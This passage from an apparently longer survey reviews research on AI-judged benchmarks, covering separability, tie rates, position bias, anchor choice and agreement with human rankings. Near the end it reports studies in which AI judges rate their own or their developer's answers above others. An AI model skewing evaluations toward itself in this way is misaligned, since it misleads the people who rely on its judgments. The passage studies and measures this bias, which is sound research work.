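In their own experiment, 20 models answered 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people, and each model then judged all the answers against those of one anchor, Qwen1.5-32B. Every judge saw the same answers, so differences in separability came from the judges. Separability ranged from 25.3% with Qwen1.5-32B as the judge to 73.7% with Mistral Large. A model's performance on the dilemmas was a poor guide to how well it separated the contestants. Mistral Large ranked 15th of 20 as a contestant, while Gemini 1.0 Pro ranked fourth but separated only 30.5% of pairs. Consistency was a better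 guide. Mistral Large kept its preference in 72.5% of cases when the two answers swapped places, compared with 23.5% for Qwen1.5-32B, and the scoring counted every inconsistent result as a tie.

Pooling every verdict from all twenty judges raised separability to 90.5%. Some of that gain is probably illusory, because a bootstrap that resamples single verdicts wrongly treats twenty opinions on the same dilemma as independent evidence. When Zhao and colleagues instead reduced the judges' opinions to a majority vote, separability was 73.7%, no better than Mistral Large achieved alone.

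Separability also depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues kept the same judge and 20 contestants but replaced the Arena-Hard prompts with each of two random samples of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Separability fell from 80.5% to 74.7% with one sample and 76.3% with the other. (Arena-Hard's figure is lower here than in the table because the judge compared each pair in only one order.) Agreement with the human ranking fell much further, from 84.2% to 57.5% and 66.1%.

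Separability can range from 0% to 100% depending on which models are compared. On the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, none of the intervals for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Medium and Llama 2 70B overlap, so their separability is 100%. The first five models in a later table in the Arena-Hard paper are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of GPT-4o, an earlier GPT-4 Turbo and Athene-70B. Their scores run from 77.6 to 79.3 and every pair of intervals overlaps, so their separability is 0%. Both tables use the same judge, prompts and anchor. The intervals alone can't show whether the judge was unable to tell these models apart or the models were about equally good. Either way, an anchor that loses almost four times out of five compresses the gaps between strong models.

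### What the final score hides

Separability describes the final scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined the verdicts used to compute them. They gave four judges the Arena-Hard prompts and a rubric whose criteria were correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each pair of answers, the judge decided which was better on each criterion and then overall, using the same five-step scale each time.

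If a judge follows the rubric, its verdicts on the criteria should predict its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the criteria, to allow for more complicated ways of combining them. The judge's "schematic adherence" is the share of variation in the overall verdict that the better version explains. On average, about 55% of the variation remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Scores on most pairs of the five criteria also had a correlation above 0.93, which suggests that they all reflected one general impression.

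Not all of the unexplained variation is noise. The judge had instructions to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, and a regression with one fixed set of weights cannot capture those decisions. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning first, the software also failed to extract 13% to 17% of its scores and recorded them as "no preference". All four judges were small or ageing models by 2025, so the percentages may not apply to the leading judges of 2026.

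Arena-Hard then fits its Bradley-Terry scores to the overall verdicts, counting a strong preference as three wins. Feuer and colleagues call this an Elo conversion. In their regression on the final scores, the criteria explained 99.8% to 100% of the variation. They conclude that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

Averaging probably accounts for much of this. Each final score combines hundreds of verdicts, so variation that is independent across prompts mostly cancels out. A near-perfect fit is also easy to get with five closely correlated criteria and only about a dozen models. The hidden variation matters more if it comes from a preference for something the rubric doesn't mention, because that can change the ranking.

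Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a similar contrast on Arena-Hard's second version without using a rubric. GPT-4.1 compared the answers of GPT-4.1 mini with those of the anchor, o3-mini, on 500 prompts. Yorke chose these two models because their published comparison was close to 50%, and ran the judge three times with identical settings. The result changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of the prompts, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point between runs. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models, because several neighbours were within about two points of it.

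### Ties

The tie rate is how often the judge finds no difference between two answers to the same prompt. It should rise as the models get closer in quality, but a high tie rate can also come from an insensitive judge. Suppose a judge perceives the true gap in quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and declares a tie whenever the perceived gap is smaller than 0.5. It would tie 6% of the time when the true gap is 2, 24% when the gap is 1 and 38% when there is no gap. A less sensitive judge that needs a perceived gap of 1 would tie 48% of the time at a true gap of 1, which is more often than the first judge ties on answers of equal quality.

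*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models judging search results tied more often, as expected, when the two passages were closer in relevance. Several models compared passages of different relevance in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45%. One judge, Gemma, tied on 43.7% of pairs but chose the worse passage on only 5.9%. Errors of this kind mostly narrow the gaps in a ranking and seldom reverse its order.

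Removing the option to tie adds no information, because a judge that sees no difference between two answers can at best pick one at random. Suppose the judge would have tied on 40% of prompts and split its other verdicts evenly. Random picks keep the expected win rate at 50%, but they add enough noise that the benchmark needs two-thirds more prompts for the same precision.

Judges often pick by position rather than at random, though. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The summaries were cut to similar lengths, and many were near-paraphrases of each other. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the result on 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues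 suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see a difference in quality. This is plausible but unproven, because the reversed pairs were hardly more alike in wording than the rest and nobody had rated their quality.

Running each comparison in both orders turns these reversals into ties, while running it only once, with the anchor always first, adds the bias to every contestant's score. Repeating a comparison in the same order won't expose the bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges on MT-Bench answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly repeatable but chose the answer in one position about 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly balanced, while GPT-5.4 chose one position about 58% of the time.

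Allowing ties does not reliably make verdicts more consistent when the order of the two summaries is swapped. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the "equal" option, and no judge used it more than 26% of the time. Adding the option made verdicts less consistent across the two orders in six of eight settings. Inconsistency fell by 44% to 65% when judges could declare a tie and also analysed both summaries on each criterion before choosing, compared with judging each criterion without either measure. But much of this improvement came from judges declining to choose a winner. They called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders and chose the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%.

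Tie rates also depend heavily on whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, which left 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the same pairs directly, only 3.9% were tied. The chance of picking the better answer, with ties broken at random, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Most of the ties came from the coarse scores, and GPT-5 could detect many of the differences when it compared the answers directly.

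Evidence on ties between strong, closely matched models is thin. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 tied on 18.5% of prompts when it reasoned before its verdict, and on 41% to 53% when it gave only the verdict. It compared the same answers under each set of instructions, so the instructions alone more than doubled the tie rate. Testing whether ties increase once contestants overtake the judge would require keeping the instructions fixed while varying the contestants from weaker to stronger than the judge. Neither Yorke's experiment nor the GPT-5 experiment did this. A low tie rate is also not always a good sign. On three prompts, both contestants' answers passed Yorke's correctness checks, but the judges still often named a winner, and which model won depended on the judge and its instructions.

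## Agreement with human rankings among the best and the closest models

A high overall tau can hide errors on pairs of similar models, such as two versions of one model trained in slightly different ways. Developers most often need to compare such pairs. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu et al.) tests how well eight popular benchmarks agree with human voters on close pairs alone.

### Pairs with nearly equal scores

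The method of measuring agreement only among close systems comes from research on automatic summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the old one by about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When they looked only at pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1 rankings had almost no correlation with human rankings.

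Xu and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's ranking as the human reference. They computed Kendall's tau over all pairs of models, and then only over pairs whose benchmark scores differed by less than a chosen margin. For each benchmark, they picked out the margin that matched the improvements reported in recent papers, which was 2 points for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and 0.5 for MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 | Within 2 | Within 0.5 |
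|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 | 0.263 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 | −0.083 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.349 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 | −0.600 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means about 93% of pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking, and a tau of 0.196 means about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

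MT-Bench's tau is much higher, at 0.746 for pairs within 2 points, but its scores run from 1 to 10, so 2 points is more than a fifth of the scale. Half a point is comparable to 5 or 6 points on a scale of 100, and for pairs within half a point, MT-Bench's tau is 0.349, which is close to Arena-Hard's and below AlpacaEval's.

MixEval-Hard consists of questions with known answers, taken from existing tests, yet its agreement with the voters falls at least as steeply as that of the benchmarks where a judge picks the better answer. A judge's preferences therefore can't be the only cause. Very few pairs of models fall within the smallest margins, so a tau of −0.600 could come from five pairs with four in the wrong order.

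The method also partly explains the low agreement figures. Xu and colleagues select pairs by the benchmark's own scores, so they compare models that the benchmark scored almost equally. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a gap of less than 2 points can easily be chance. The low figures are a good reason to ignore a two-point gain on AlpacaEval, which is how Xu and colleagues use them, but they are weaker evidence about the judge.

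The human reference is also old and contains no model from 2025 or 2026. The paper dates its copy of the ranking to 15 May 2024, although its tables include human scores for models released that June and July. Agreement may be worse for newer models, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it averaged only about 0.48 across 22 of them. Some researchers also doubt that Chatbot Arena is a sound reference.

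### Anchors of different strength

Xu and colleagues also sorted the models into four tiers by their human scores, to see whether an anchor works best for models of about its own strength. They first tested this without an AI judge, using 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes. For each of ten anchors, they kept only the votes involving that model, ranked the other models by their win rates against it, and compared the result with the official ranking.

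Anchors generally gave better rankings of models near their own tier. Of the ten anchors, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval uses, gave the worst overall agreement with human rankings, with a tau of 0.40, but it gave the best ordering of the top-tier models.

With an AI judge, the pattern was much less clear. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 anchors. For pairs within 2 points, average tau ranged only from −0.006 with second-tier anchors to 0.136 with the weakest anchors, and they found no clear rule for choosing an anchor. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried each of 18 models as the anchor and found that with most strong judges, a stronger anchor gave a ranking further from the human one.

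There is only weak evidence that using several anchors helps. WildBench averages over three anchors, and for pairs of models within 2 points its tau is 0.455, compared with 0.000, −0.333 and −0.429 for the three anchors separately. But the 0.455 is based on only eleven pairs in the published scores, eight in the human order and three reversed. Using three anchors also takes three times as many verdicts as using one. When Xu and colleagues mixed anchors on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of verdicts, no mixture was consistently better than a single anchor.

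### Why agreement falls in any narrow range

Agreement would fall among close models even with a perfect judge. A benchmark has a limited number of prompts and a human ranking has a limited number of votes, so both measure the gap between two models with random error. If the true gap is small, the error can reverse the order of the two models in either ranking.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, includes a formula for the size of this effect. It applies to two independent measurements without bias. Let Δ be the true gap between two models, N the number of items in each measurement, and σ the spread of a model's score from item to item. The expected agreement on the order of the pair is

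[erf(|Δ|√N / 2σ)]²

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. The result is on the same scale as Kendall's tau, and averaging it over all pairs gives the expected tau. If the human ranking were exact, only the other measurement could be wrong, and the formula would not need the square.

| True gap, in standard errors of the measured gap | Expected tau if the human ranking is exact | Expected tau if it is as noisy as the benchmark |
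|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 3 | more than 0.99 | 0.99 |

A benchmark with a flawless judge would therefore have a tau of about 0.15 on pairs of models half a standard error apart. This is close to what Xu and colleagues found for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard on pairs within 2 points of each other.

Human rankings can be noisy. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the documents behind two sets of human ratings, each covering 100 summaries per system, and found that two rankings made this way agreed at a tau of at most 0.8 to 0.85. Chatbot Arena's official ranking uses far more votes. The single-anchor rankings in Xu and colleagues' first experiment used only about 4,900 human votes per anchor, or roughly 80 per opponent, and their agreement with the official ranking never rose above 0.58.

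Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, tested the objection on automatic measures of summary quality. An earlier study by Maxime Peyrard had concluded that such measures disagree about good summaries in particular, but it compared the full range of summaries with the best ones, so the range narrowed as quality rose. Bhandari and colleagues instead divided the range into equal thirds. On one dataset, BERTScore and MoverScore agreed at a tau of 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.30 in the bottom third, 0.40 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. Some other pairs of measures agreed least at the top and some agreed most there, with no clear trend. The study ranked single summaries rather than systems and used no human judgments, but the effect of a narrower range on agreement applies in those cases too. Bhandari and colleagues recommend comparing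 ranges of equal width.

### Separating noise from a judge ceiling

If a judge's ability limits how well it ranks models, its agreement with human rankings should be lower among models stronger than the judge than among weaker models that are just as far apart. To test this, researchers would group models into bands of equal width by human rating, some below the judge and some above it, with the same prompts and about the same number of human votes in each band. Splitting the votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much agreement the human data allow. Researchers would then repeat the test with a stronger judge on the same answers. If the first judge's ability was the limit, agreement should improve most in the upper bands.

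No study in this section does all of this. Gao and colleagues come closest to removing the human noise. They select close pairs by human rating and keep only those whose Chatbot Arena confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement still fell sharply with almost every combination of judge and scoring method they tried. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 25 points for pairs up to about 40 Arena points apart. At a gap of 40 Arena points, voters prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

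Noise in the votes is unlikely to explain much of that drop, but sampling error in the benchmark is still a possible cause. With 805 prompts, sampling error should seldom reverse the order of two models 40 points apart, but it could often do so when they are 10 points apart. The judge may also have favoured certain styles, or the two rankings may differ because voters use their own prompts and a model can be better on one set of prompts than on another.

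GPT-4o had trouble judging close pairs even though it was probably stronger than every model it ranked. Those models ranged from Vicuna 33B up to GPT-4 Turbo, which GPT-4o succeeded. A ceiling on the judge's ability is therefore a poor explanation for the trouble.

Xu and colleagues published WildBench scores for 21 models, which allow a rough comparison of the top tier with the others. The table counts the pairs of models within each tier that WildBench ranks in the same order as humans do, leaving out two pairs with tied human ratings.

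| Tier by human rating | Models | Range of human ratings | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 1209 to 1285 | 15 of 15 |
| Second | 5 | 1157 to 1206 | 6 of 9 |
| Third | 5 | 1099 to 1152 | 8 of 10 |
| Bottom | 5 | 990 to 1084 | 9 of 9 |

WildBench uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. The judge ranked the whole top tier in the same order as human voters, even though the tier includes three models that voters rated above a version of GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). As the narrow-range objection predicts, the judge's errors fall in the two middle tiers, where the human ratings span only about 50 points, compared with 76 at the top and 94 at the bottom.

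The top tier's perfect result is partly luck, since three of its models are within 0.6 points of one another on WildBench. The groups are also very small, and the best contestants were only slightly ahead of the judge, so the comparison can't rule out a ceiling for contestants that are far ahead.

### The same dispute in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over much the same statistics. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested Umbrela, the language-model judge described earlier, on 77 sets of search results that 19 teams submitted to TREC. For 27 queries, NIST's assessors graded the passages by hand from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and Umbrela, running on GPT-4o, graded the same passages independently.

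The two rankings of the submissions agreed at a tau of 0.890 when the score covered the first 20 results of each search, and 0.944 when it covered the first 100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that Umbrela's grades can replace human ones for ranking whole systems. Agreement on single queries was much lower, averaging 0.553 for the first 20 results, but many of the differences cancelled out over the 27 queries.

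Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that weak submissions had inflated the overall figure. Removing the bottom 15 of 75 submissions made little difference, with tau at about 0.85. But tau was 0.51 among the best 20 by human grades and 0.56 among the best 15. Umbrela and the assessors disagreed about which submission was better in 24% of pairs among the top 20 and 21% among the top 15. The assessors ranked fifth the submission that Umbrela ranked first, and Umbrela ranked the assessors' first choice sixth.

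Clarke and Dietz concede that some of this may be noise, because people had graded only 27 queries and the study gave no error bars. Upadhyay and colleagues' own results suggest that the number of queries matters a good deal, since tau over the whole field fell from 0.890 to 0.811 on average when they used only 18 of the 27 queries, and to 0.768 with nine. Clarke and Dietz also report no tau for a group of 20 submissions lower down the ranking, so their figures can't show whether agreement at the top differs from agreement elsewhere. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't have a second group of assessors grade the same queries, which would have shown how well two sets of human grades agree about the best submissions.

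One disagreement is clearly more than noise. A University of Waterloo team built a submission to exploit automatic grading by having GPT-4o, the model behind Umbrela, choose and order its results. The submission ranked fifth under Umbrela's grades and 28th under the human assessors' grades.

Clarke and Dietz's simulation, described earlier, tested what would happen if everyone did something similar. When Umbrela re-sorted every submission's results before grading them, tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 and 0.38 among the top 10. Among the top five it was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would produce a tau that low about a quarter of the time, so the negative figure means little by itself. The drop among the top 60, from about 0.85 to 0.63, is stronger evidence that sharing a judge's preferences damages the ranking, although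 re-sorting also made the submissions more alike.

Results for the top-ranked systems are more mixed in other years of TREC. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) compared rankings based on human and GPT-4 grades for the search tasks of 2019 to 2023. On a common measure of search quality, switching from tau to a version that gives more weight to errors near the top lowered agreement from 0.85 to 0.77 in 2022 but only from 0.80 to 0.79 in 2019. A third statistic, which depends mainly on the first three or four places, ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 depending on the year.

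Otero and colleagues also found that, with equal numbers of queries, 36% to 67% of the system pairs that did not differ significantly under human grades did differ significantly under GPT-4's. They count all of these as false positives. Some may be real differences that the human grades were too noisy to detect, and the two sets of grades also covered different queries. Random error in GPT-4's grades would have reduced the number of significant differences, but a systematic preference could also explain the extra ones.

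### Crowding without an AI judge

The best models can also be hard to separate on tests that no AI judge marks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects scores for 34 models from ten developers, up to March 2026. The five best models on SWE-bench Verified, where a program tests the model's fixes to real software, were within 1.3 points of one another. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the order of those five could easily be due to chance.

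Amin interprets the leaders' close scores as a sign that models were nearing the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, and recommends moving to tests where the leaders still differ. The spread among leading models was 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 26.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. But Claude Opus 4.7, released just after the data ended, scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly 7 points above the previous best. Scores could therefore still rise at least somewhat, and the five leaders had been about equally good at the test.

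Among more recent models, close rankings vary considerably from one benchmark to another. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) used November 2026 results from nine benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It predicted the order of pairs of recent models on one benchmark from the other eight. For pairs near the top and within three places of each other, the predictions were right 71% of the time, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.42. The typical gap on the ninth benchmark was 6.5 points, large enough that the benchmarks probably reward somewhat different abilities. An AI-judged benchmark and a human vote may differ for the same reason, without either being wrong.

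Lin and Lin also measured how chance alone affects the order of models. They took models' saved answers to competition mathematics questions and split them into two halves, each with 180 answers per model to the same questions. In the first half, there were 32 pairs of models in which both got at least 95% right and their scores differed by a single answer. In the second half, 8 of those pairs were in the opposite order.

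## Experiments that swap the anchor or the judge

Low agreement with human voters can come from the judge, the anchor, the prompts or the votes. Several experiments narrow down the cause by reusing the same prompts and answers and replacing only the anchor or only the judge.

### Twenty-two anchors for the same answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor, working from the models' answers to Arena-Hard's second version. Five openly available judges, from the small Qwen3 8B to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B, compared every pair of models on all 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 verdicts. Each judge's verdicts produced one ranking based on all the pairs and 22 others, each based only on comparisons with one anchor. An anchor is good if its ranking is close to the ranking based on all the pairs.

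With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking based on this anchor had a tau of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, which means it reversed 5 of the 231 pairs. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 reversed pairs. Agreement was high for anchors in the middle of the ranking and low for those at either end.

The evidence that the strongest anchor does harm is firmer than the evidence that weak anchors do. o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges, and it reversed 39 pairs when GPT-OSS 120B was the judge. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak anchor, was second-worst with DeepSeek-V3 but better than average with both GPT-OSS judges. In a smaller rerun on AlpacaEval with 11 older models, the mid-ranked Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.964 as the anchor, compared with 0.818 for GPT-4o and 0.600 for the weak Falcon 40B.

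Counting the pairs of models that each prompt distinguishes explains the curve. Suppose the judge can only declare a win or a loss. If 10 of the anchor's 21 rivals beat it on a prompt, that prompt distinguishes each of those 10 from each of the other 11, or 110 of the 210 pairs of rivals. If only one rival beats the anchor, the prompt distinguishes 20 pairs. If none does, it distinguishes no pairs, which happened on most prompts with o3 as the anchor.

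Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if the two contestants get different results against the anchor. The informative share ranged from 45% with o3 as the anchor to 61% with o3 Mini, and anchors with a higher share generally gave better rankings. A narrow loss and a clear loss count as different results in these figures, but the rankings used only wins, ties and losses, so the share of comparisons that helped to order the models was probably lower.

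Even with a better anchor, the benchmark is too small to separate close rivals. Detecting an edge of 55 to 45 would take 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor, or 1,372 with o3, and the benchmark has 750. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the margin of each verdict, lowers the requirement to about 930 with a typical anchor.

The advice to choose a mediocre anchor applies to ranking a whole field. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that if the models being compared are all strong, the anchor should be about as strong as they are, and that operators have to keep replacing it as the field improves. They didn't test this on the top few models alone, but it fits the earlier finding in *The Progress Illusion* that GPT-4 Turbo was the worst of ten anchors overall and the best for ordering the top tier. Checking an anchor takes little work, since with eight or more models, ten prompts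 were enough to predict fairly well how informative each anchor would be on the full benchmark.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the anchor

The all-pairs ranking has no anchor, so comparing it with Chatbot Arena's human ranking shows how much disagreement remains without one.

| Judge | Tau with human ranking, all pairs | Average over 22 anchors | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305 |
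| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257 |

For every judge, an anchor of average strength does about as well as comparing all the pairs, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Using o3 as the anchor lowers tau by 0.08 to 0.22. Replacing a badly placed anchor can therefore help a lot, but the improvement is limited. Even with no anchor, the best judge put only about 76% of pairs in the human order, and the remaining disagreement must come from the judge, the prompts or the votes.

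Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge, and often more. Agreement with humans differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors. This comparison favours the anchor because it covers 22 anchors but only five judges, and the range of a larger set is usually wider. The standard deviation is about 0.07 across the judges and 0.04 to 0.07 across the anchors, so the data seem to support the claim that the anchor matters about as much as the judge, but not that it often matters more. None of the five judges was a leading commercial model.

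In the same data, a judge's consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy. Qwen3 8B's anchor-based rankings matched its own all-pairs ranking with an average tau of 0.904, and DeepSeek-V3's matched its own with an average of 0.901. Yet Qwen3 8B agreed with people far less than DeepSeek-V3 did.

### Weak and strong judges on the same answers

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, then had each model mark all the answers from 1 to 10. The models range from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The columns below show the marks each judge gave.

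| Contestant | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |
| Range, all five | 0.15 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.69 |
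| Range, first three | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The weak judge compressed the scores. Qwen 2.5 7B put all five contestants within 0.15 points of one another, and every pair of confidence intervals overlapped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers and spread them over 2.69 points. The anchor can't explain the difference, because single-answer grading doesn't use one.

The last row shows that a stronger judge did not clearly separate the leaders. Replacing Qwen with Claude multiplied the range of the whole field by about 18, but the three strongest contestants stayed within 0.19 points of one another and their intervals still overlapped. They may be about equally good at MT-Bench, or they may have reached the limit of its scale, since Gemini gave all three more than 9.6 out of 10. The judges of the top three were those same three models, so the experiment has no judge that is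 clearly stronger than the best contestants.

Of the five judges, only GPT-5.2 separated all three leaders, and it was also the only one to rank GPT-5.2 first. Its high separability may come partly from favouring its own answers, so separability alone may overstate how discerning it is.

Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the five judges at random, ranked the models by its marks, and checked whether the winner matched the winner by the average of all five judges. The winners differed about half the time, whether the judge marked five answers per question or fifty. When the judges took turns instead, the winners differed 20% of the time with five answers and 0.2% with fifty. This shows that taking turns can reproduce the average of the five judges without having all five mark every answer, but it can't show whether that average is right.

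The choice of judge affected the ranking less on MindEval, a test of simulated mental-health support sessions with specific clinical criteria. Four of the five judges produced the same order, including Llama 3.3 70B, which came fourth as a contestant. Only Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a different model first. The size of the winner's lead varied more with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the second-placed model by 0.16 points on a five-point scale with Llama as the judge, 0.29 with GPT-5.2, 0.77 with Gemini and 1.45 with Claude itself.

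### When a judge favours its own answers

Claude's large lead when it is the judge suggests that self-preference could instead explain many judge effects. A judge that favours its own answers, or those of related models, can distort a ranking even if it is the strongest model in the field. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that several leading models are good at telling good answers from bad ones but still strongly favour their own.

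A judge may also rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, account for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. For each answer, the researchers averaged the ranks given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places.

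All eight judges, including those whose answers the others ranked among the worst, favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted when the judges had no grading criteria and shrank by only about 0.09 places when they could see the models' names. It was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients (0.53 to 0.62 places).

Self-preference and lack of ability partly overlap. A model that makes a medical error in its own answer will probably accept the same error when it judges, because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Ansari and colleagues' measure can't distinguish this from a preference for familiar phrasing. The two problems affect a leaderboard differently, though. A judge that can't detect differences between answers shrinks the gaps between all models, whoever made them, while self-preference shifts only the positions of the judge and related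 models.

This difference helps to interpret a judge swap in which the leader's advantage shrank sharply. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated. One of its measures, Recovery, concerns the end of a conversation. For example, a user who has been preparing an exhibition says that the paperwork is finished and that loading the car comes next. A model earns credit for suggesting a packing order based on the equipment discussed earlier, but none for wishing the user luck.

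OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the grading criteria and also graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first. Harfi and colleagues therefore had two judges from other developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, regrade the same answers from seven models in 50 of the conversations. On Recovery, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 percentage points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 points with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. It stayed first on this measure with every judge, but not on the overall score:

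| Contestant | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

The lead may have shrunk from 25.5 points to 8.2 or 5.0 because GPT-5.4 inflated it or because Claude and Kimi compressed it. The overall scores favour the first explanation. If Claude and Kimi were less sensitive judges, they would also have narrowed the gaps between the other six contestants, but those six span 13.0 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 17.6 with Claude and 14.0 with Kimi.

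The three judges also gave similar average marks, between 57 and 58.5. Yet GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each got their highest score from their own developer's judge, 5 to 7 points above the average of the other two. If judges did not favor their own developer's models, all three models would show this pattern by chance about once in 27 times. The choice of conversations gives each score a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, but all three judges graded the same answers, so that error largely cancels when comparing judges.

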